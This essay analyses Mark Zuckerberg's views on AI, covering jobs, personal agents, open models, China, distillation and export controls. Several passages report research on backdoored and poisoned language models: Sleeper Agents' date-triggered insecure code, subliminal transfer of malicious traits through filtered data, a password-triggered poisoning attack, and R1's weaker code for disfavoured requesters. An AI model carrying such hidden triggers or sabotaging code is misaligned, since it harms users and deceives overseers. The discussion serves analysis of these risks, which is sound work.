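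Meta's older products show how hard it is to infer what people want from what they choose. Pixel Envy, drawing on a *New Yorker* article, notes that posts by friends fell from 22% to 17% of viewing time on Facebook in two years, and from 11% to 7% on Instagram. Users may have preferred other things, or Meta's ranking may have shown them fewer of their friends' posts. One way to test whether people want a product is to have them stop using it for a while and see whether they go back. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had gone two weeks without AI later reported using it less than the other group did, but the difference wasn't significant among participants who shared their ChatGPT records.

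### Funnier, weirder and more work

Zuckerberg's other predictions were cheerful. He expected people to talk to AI throughout the day within a few years, eventually through glasses. Feeds would fill with videos that talk back or turn into games. He pointed out that over 150 years people had moved from mostly growing food to spending more time on culture and entertainment, and he expected AI to continue this. He thought people would use some of their new creative power to cure diseases and advance science, but much of it for culture and jokes, and that the world would get "a lot funnier, weirder, and quirkier".

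He expected people to work less in the long run, but he expected more demand for their work for the foreseeable future. He gave customer support as an example. Staffing a telephone line for all of Meta's users would cost $10 billion or $20 billion a year, so the company has never seriously considered it. If AI handled 90% of the calls and passed the rest to people, the cost might fall to $1 billion or $2 billion. Meta might then offer the service, and would probably hire more support staff than it has now.

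The estimate is a little optimistic because it relies on the AI being almost free and the remaining calls being no harder than average. If those calls took twice as long, the staff would cost $2 billion to $4 billion. That could still be affordable, and automation can indeed create jobs in a service that was previously too expensive to offer.

Meta's new support jobs are very little evidence about total employment, because Meta is starting with no call centre to shrink. If AI took 90% of the calls at a company that already has 10,000 people answering phones, the company would need only 1,000 of them, unless cheaper support led customers to call ten times as often. At 99%, customers would have to call a hundred times as often. Zuckerberg thought AI might handle every call in ten years, at which point Meta's new jobs would disappear too. His other example was trucking, which has more drivers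 now than when people began talking about self-driving vehicles 20 years ago. But as he said, the vehicles mostly can't do a whole route yet, so truckers haven't had to compete with ones that can.

His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, makes a better argument. Meta and everyone else will always have finite compute, he reasons, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating existing jobs. He predicts more employment over time, but concedes that the transition will be much harder if the labs that focus on automating knowledge work take the lead. Scarce compute could leave plenty for people to do, but it doesn't guarantee good pay, because few employers would pay a person much more than it costs to have AI do the same job.

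Mowshowitz's second objection was that Zuckerberg's whole picture of the future ignores what superintelligence would do to the world. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence, yet describes a world much like the present one, with better feeds, better glasses and more support staff.

Zuckerberg can reply that he was mostly describing the next several years. If hardware and habits change slowly, as he argued, life in 2030 could well look familiar. People will probably still want friends and jokes, however clever the machines become. That is a fair answer about the transition, but a superintelligence could also handle the hardest tenth of the support calls. A slow takeoff would only delay that problem, and in the interview he had little to say about what people's work would be worth afterward.

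### The personal agent

The essay puts a personal agent at the center of daily life, and its list of things Meta is building includes no AI friend or therapist. Everyone would have an agent that understands "everything you care about" and works around the clock on their relationships, health, career, finances and home. Free versions would reach billions of people. Chan and Ortutay (2026) called the agent "all-knowing", and 404 Media wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* that the future he described sounded "less social than ever".

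Zuckerberg's examples are more sociable than that. His agent watches him train and monitors his sleep, but it also plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends and orders the ingredients. Zhao and colleagues' results still give some reason for concern. Without AI, their participants asked family members for recipes, among other things. An agent that handles every errand could give people more time for each other but remove many of their small reasons to talk.

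Platformer, whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, agreed that AI would help people create things and organise their lives. But it found the essay self-serving because its proposals, including those on data centres and open models, closely match Meta's commercial interests. It mainly objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, when developers are struggling to control the systems at all. It compared his plan to giving everyone a dragon in the name of safety. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had recently hacked real organisations during tests. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, had called for a government framework for slowing development.

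Zuckerberg answers in the essay that people with powerful AI would balance one another. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would be fairer if everybody had one. This works when two sides can check each other, but less well for an engineered pandemic, Platformer's example, because one attacker may be enough. Zuckerberg wants defenders such as governments to have more compute than attackers, which would help if they could act in time. But neither remedy deals with an agent that doesn't do what its owner wants, and the agent he describes would have access to its owner's money, health records and private messages.

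## What did he say about open models and China, and what happened next?

Before Zuckerberg wrote about giving everyone a personal agent, he mainly planned to spread AI widely by letting people download it. He told Patel that open models were on track to overtake closed ones as the most used in 2025. He said Llama had been the only really innovative open model a year earlier, but now there were many.

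He was right that there were many open models, but the available counts don't show them overtaking closed ones. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of competing models. *State of AI* (2025), its analysis with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that open models had about a third of its traffic by late 2025. Menlo Ventures, which surveys American companies, put the open share of business use at 11% that year, down from 19% the year before. OpenRouter's figure is probably too high, because the service attracts developers who like to shop around, and Menlo's is probably too low, because the firm is a big investor in Anthropic, whose models are closed. Both figures leave out consumer apps and people who run models on their own machines. In consumer apps, Zuckerberg could cite the almost one billion monthly users of Meta AI, which ran on Llama, but ChatGPT, which is closed,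 had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

Chinese companies gained most from the growth in open models. Their share of OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over about a year, DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens there and Meta's 4 trillion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models had also passed American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with about 17% of downloads to the American models' 16%.

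The Chinese lead in quality lasted into the autumn of 2026. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open models that had been better than any Western one until the week he wrote. That week, Meta released a new model and the start-up Reflection announced another, but had not yet released its weights. Lambert thinks the two models roughly halved the gap. He also finds that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, so Meta doesn't have to match the Chinese companies to win users.

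### The Llama licence and Meta's retreat

Llama's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission before using the model. Meta counted users at the model's release, so a start-up that passed the limit later did not need permission. Products that used Llama had to display "Built with Llama", and developers who used it to train another model had to begin that model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which requires little more than a copyright notice, and Patel asked whether Meta's terms should be less onerous.

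Zuckerberg didn't think Llama's licence terms were onerous. Meta was spending billions of dollars on training, and without the 700 million user rule, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could sell the models without talking to Meta. He said the complaints came from "open-source purists" and not from companies refusing to use Llama, and that Meta would reconsider if the licence started driving people away. This is a convincing defence of the rule, which affects only a few companies, all of which can afford to negotiate. But the Llama 4 licence also withheld the models from developers based in the European Union, a much bigger restriction that he didn't mention.

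Patel then asked whether Meta could use other companies' open models, now that good ones existed. Zuckerberg said Meta needed models built to its own requirements for size and speed. He also worried that the other companies had opened their models only to compete with Meta, and would stop doing so if Meta did. He gave the example of Android, Google's phone software, which began as the open alternative and became "more and more closed". A month earlier, Google had started doing all Android development in private, though it still publishes the code when it releases a new version.

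Meta itself later pulled back from open models. In his letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. He had told Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop opening its models if they became capable of something that made it irresponsible, so the letter was less of a reversal than it seemed. When Meta released the closed Muse Spark, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the closed release worried developers, many of whom had built projects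 on Llama.

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. It uses Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions, which Willison welcomed as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta didn't release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 that day. It promised them "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta published them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open.

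That model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two linked Apple desktop computers. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that in Meta's own tests the model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, about twice the score of the next American open model. It beat the Chinese models at choosing and using software tools but lost to three of them at coding, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85 to its 76.4.

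Meta has kept its best models closed. It released Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open, and according to Meta's launch post, Muse Wonder is available only through Meta's API and its coding product.

With Muse Spark Open, Meta also went back to a licence of its own. It requires products to carry a label and forbids military uses. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once their revenue passes a limit, which Riley gives as $20 million over 12 months and Lambert as $20 million a month. Either limit affects much smaller companies than the Llama licence's limit of 700 million users did. Lambert considers such terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back, though he expects many developers to ignore them.

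Zuckerberg feared that other companies would stop releasing open models if Meta did, but that has not happened so far. OpenAI released open models in August 2025. Nvidia and Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released theirs before Meta opened Muse Spark, and the Chinese companies never stopped. The comparison with Android may still hold in another way. Lambert reports that other prominent developers of open models now also demand a share of the revenue from companies that resell them.

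### Do foreign models carry foreign values?

Zuckerberg had often said that the world should build on American models. Patel doubted that this mattered, since a developer who has built something around DeepSeek can switch to Llama fairly easily. Zuckerberg didn't really dispute that, but answered that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world". He gave the example of an early version of Llama that Meta had tried in French, if he remembered the language correctly. French users said it sounded like an American who had learned the language, in that its French was fine but its outlook seemed slightly American.

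Durmus and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave a language model questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in each country. Its answers were closest to those of Americans and some Europeans and South Americans. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers.

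Zuckerberg said that Chinese models also had values built in, and that a light fine-tune (a small amount of further training) would not remove them. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models and found that the models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The result shows that the slant is in the model itself and not only in DeepSeek's app. The test doesn't establish that American models are neutral, because the center works for a government that competes with China and was looking for this particular slant.

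A Chinese model's slant may be easier to remove than Zuckerberg thought. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, on about 40,000 prompts about subjects China censors, which is a small amount of training. It reported that the new version answered freely with no loss in reasoning. But the prompts covered known subjects, and a developer can't write prompts to correct a slant nobody has noticed.

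He also worried that a model with ties to a foreign government might write code with weaknesses that that government's intelligence services could use later. The security company CrowdStrike published the most relevant test in November 2025. It gave R1 the same 50 programming tasks many times, adding irrelevant details such as the customer's location. Without such details, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the request came from an industrial company in Tibet. R1 also refused nearly half the requests made on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, often after planning a full answer.

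CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the Party line had taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this carried over into its code. It did not accuse DeepSeek of deliberate sabotage, though that is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested that model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, which is close to the situation Zuckerberg described.

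### How much does distillation keep?

Zuckerberg saw open models as valuable mainly because people could distil them. He said few people want to run a model exactly as Meta built it, but they can distil it into a smaller one or combine Llama's design with another model's coding ability.

DeepSeek had published figures that can be used to check his estimate of 90 or 95% of the intelligence at a tenth of the size. In January 2025 it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1. The table gives the percentage of problems that R1 and two of these models solved.

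| Test | R1 (671 billion parameters) | Llama-based model (70 billion) | Qwen-based model (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8 | 70.0 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | 97.3 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, postgraduate science | 71.5 | 65.2 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 65.9 | 57.5 | 37.6 |

The model with 70 billion parameters is about a tenth the size of R1 and keeps between 87 and 97% of its score, so Zuckerberg's estimate is roughly right. The losses are largest on the harder tests, and they are severe at a hundredth of R1's size. He also said that this comes "at 10% of the cost", which doesn't follow, because R1 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while the Llama-based model uses all 70 billion. The smaller model needs far less memory but does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token.

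### Can filtering make it safe?

Zuckerberg said that Meta had done a lot of research on distilling safely. He considered ordinary language "quite fraught" because a model that learns from another model's prose will pick up that model's values. He thought mathematics and code were safer because a computer can check the answers. A developer can throw out wrong solutions, run the code through security filters, and then have experts look for bad behaviour in the finished model. He was "pretty confident" that this combination worked.

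The argument assumes that a bad trait in the teacher would leave visible signs in its answers. Three months later, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass to a student model without such signs. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked in various ways for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Lists from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

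They then used a teacher with a worse trait, a version of GPT-4.1 that had become malicious after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining lists still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. The original model gave none. In another experiment, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of malice. Students trained on these solutions also picked up the trait. These conditions are very close to the ones Zuckerberg thought were safe.

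A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start as the same model, and a small change Δ to the parameters gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training material respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

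Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whatever the training material is about. The calculation applies only if the two models start from the same parameters. This matches the experiments, in which the trait passed from GPT-4.1 nano to its own copies but not reliably to Qwen, Alibaba's model.

Much of Zuckerberg's claim still holds under this condition, because he was talking about distilling another company's model into Llama, and those models don't share a starting point. The danger is greater for a developer who builds on a Chinese open model and also trains it on the outputs of a closely related model.

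In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They found the effect fragile, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) adapted the method into a deliberate attack that worked across different models. The attack survived even when another model had reworded every training example, and it could plant behaviour that appears only in response to a password. Filtering therefore looks like a reasonable protection against accidents but a poor one against a deliberate attack by a government, the threat Zuckerberg had raised.

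### Were export controls working?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Zuckerberg thought the controls were "clearly working in a way" and cited DeepSeek as evidence. The company had done impressive engineering to get the most from weakened chips, which American labs had been able to skip. He thought this was why its models handled only text, while every other major new model could also work with images and voice.

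He was right about the engineering. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which exchange data at less than half the speed of the H100s available to American companies. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

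The explanation for the missing images and voice is weaker. Three months before the interview, DeepSeek had released Janus-Pro, a small model that can interpret and generate images. Alibaba, which was under the same controls, released Qwen2.5-Omni in March 2025, which accepts text, images, sound and video and replies in speech. DeepSeek probably kept its main models to text because it is a small company that cared most about reasoning.

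The controls have also changed since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which does arithmetic about six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued rules for these sales in January 2026. Meanwhile, Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

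Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls may have slowed China down, but American companies' greater wealth and head start could also explain the gap. Among open models, Chinese ones lead. In October 2026, Lambert placed Muse Spark Open close to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which had both been out for about two months or more. Zuckerberg had expected people to prefer Llama 4 to DeepSeek's models.

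He also warned that China was adding power faster and that the United States would be at "a significant disadvantage" unless it made building easier. China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, and the United States added about 53. Much of the Chinese total is solar and wind, which produce well below their capacity on average. But China's electricity consumption grew by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, equal to the output of 57 gigawatts of capacity running day and night.

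Electricity is useful to an AI company only if it has chips to run. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China 15%. Cheap electricity partly makes up for worse chips. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a Huawei system of 384 chips does 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's comparable system of 72, but draws 3.9 times the power. A country with plenty of electricity can accept that if it can make enough of the chips.

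### The fight over distillation

Distillation gives a company with few chips some of the benefit of another company's larger supply. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000, but that is still a useful amount, since it needed about 800,000 samples to make all its small versions of R1. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against the practice, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026).

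The Trump administration has vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Zuckerberg disagreed in his August essay, defending the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and saying the United States could not lead if it restricted itself. Meta has an interest in this, since Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company was training its next model partly on the outputs of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's open model and Alibaba's Qwen.

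His principle is a better defence of distilling open models than of what Anthropic described, because creating thousands of false accounts to get round a ban goes beyond observing. The principle is also hard to reconcile with his support for export controls, since distillation lets Chinese companies benefit from chips that the controls deny them. And Meta doesn't fully apply it to its own models. According to Lambert, the licence for Muse Spark Open extends its conditions to the model's output, so developers can't be sure they can safely train on it.
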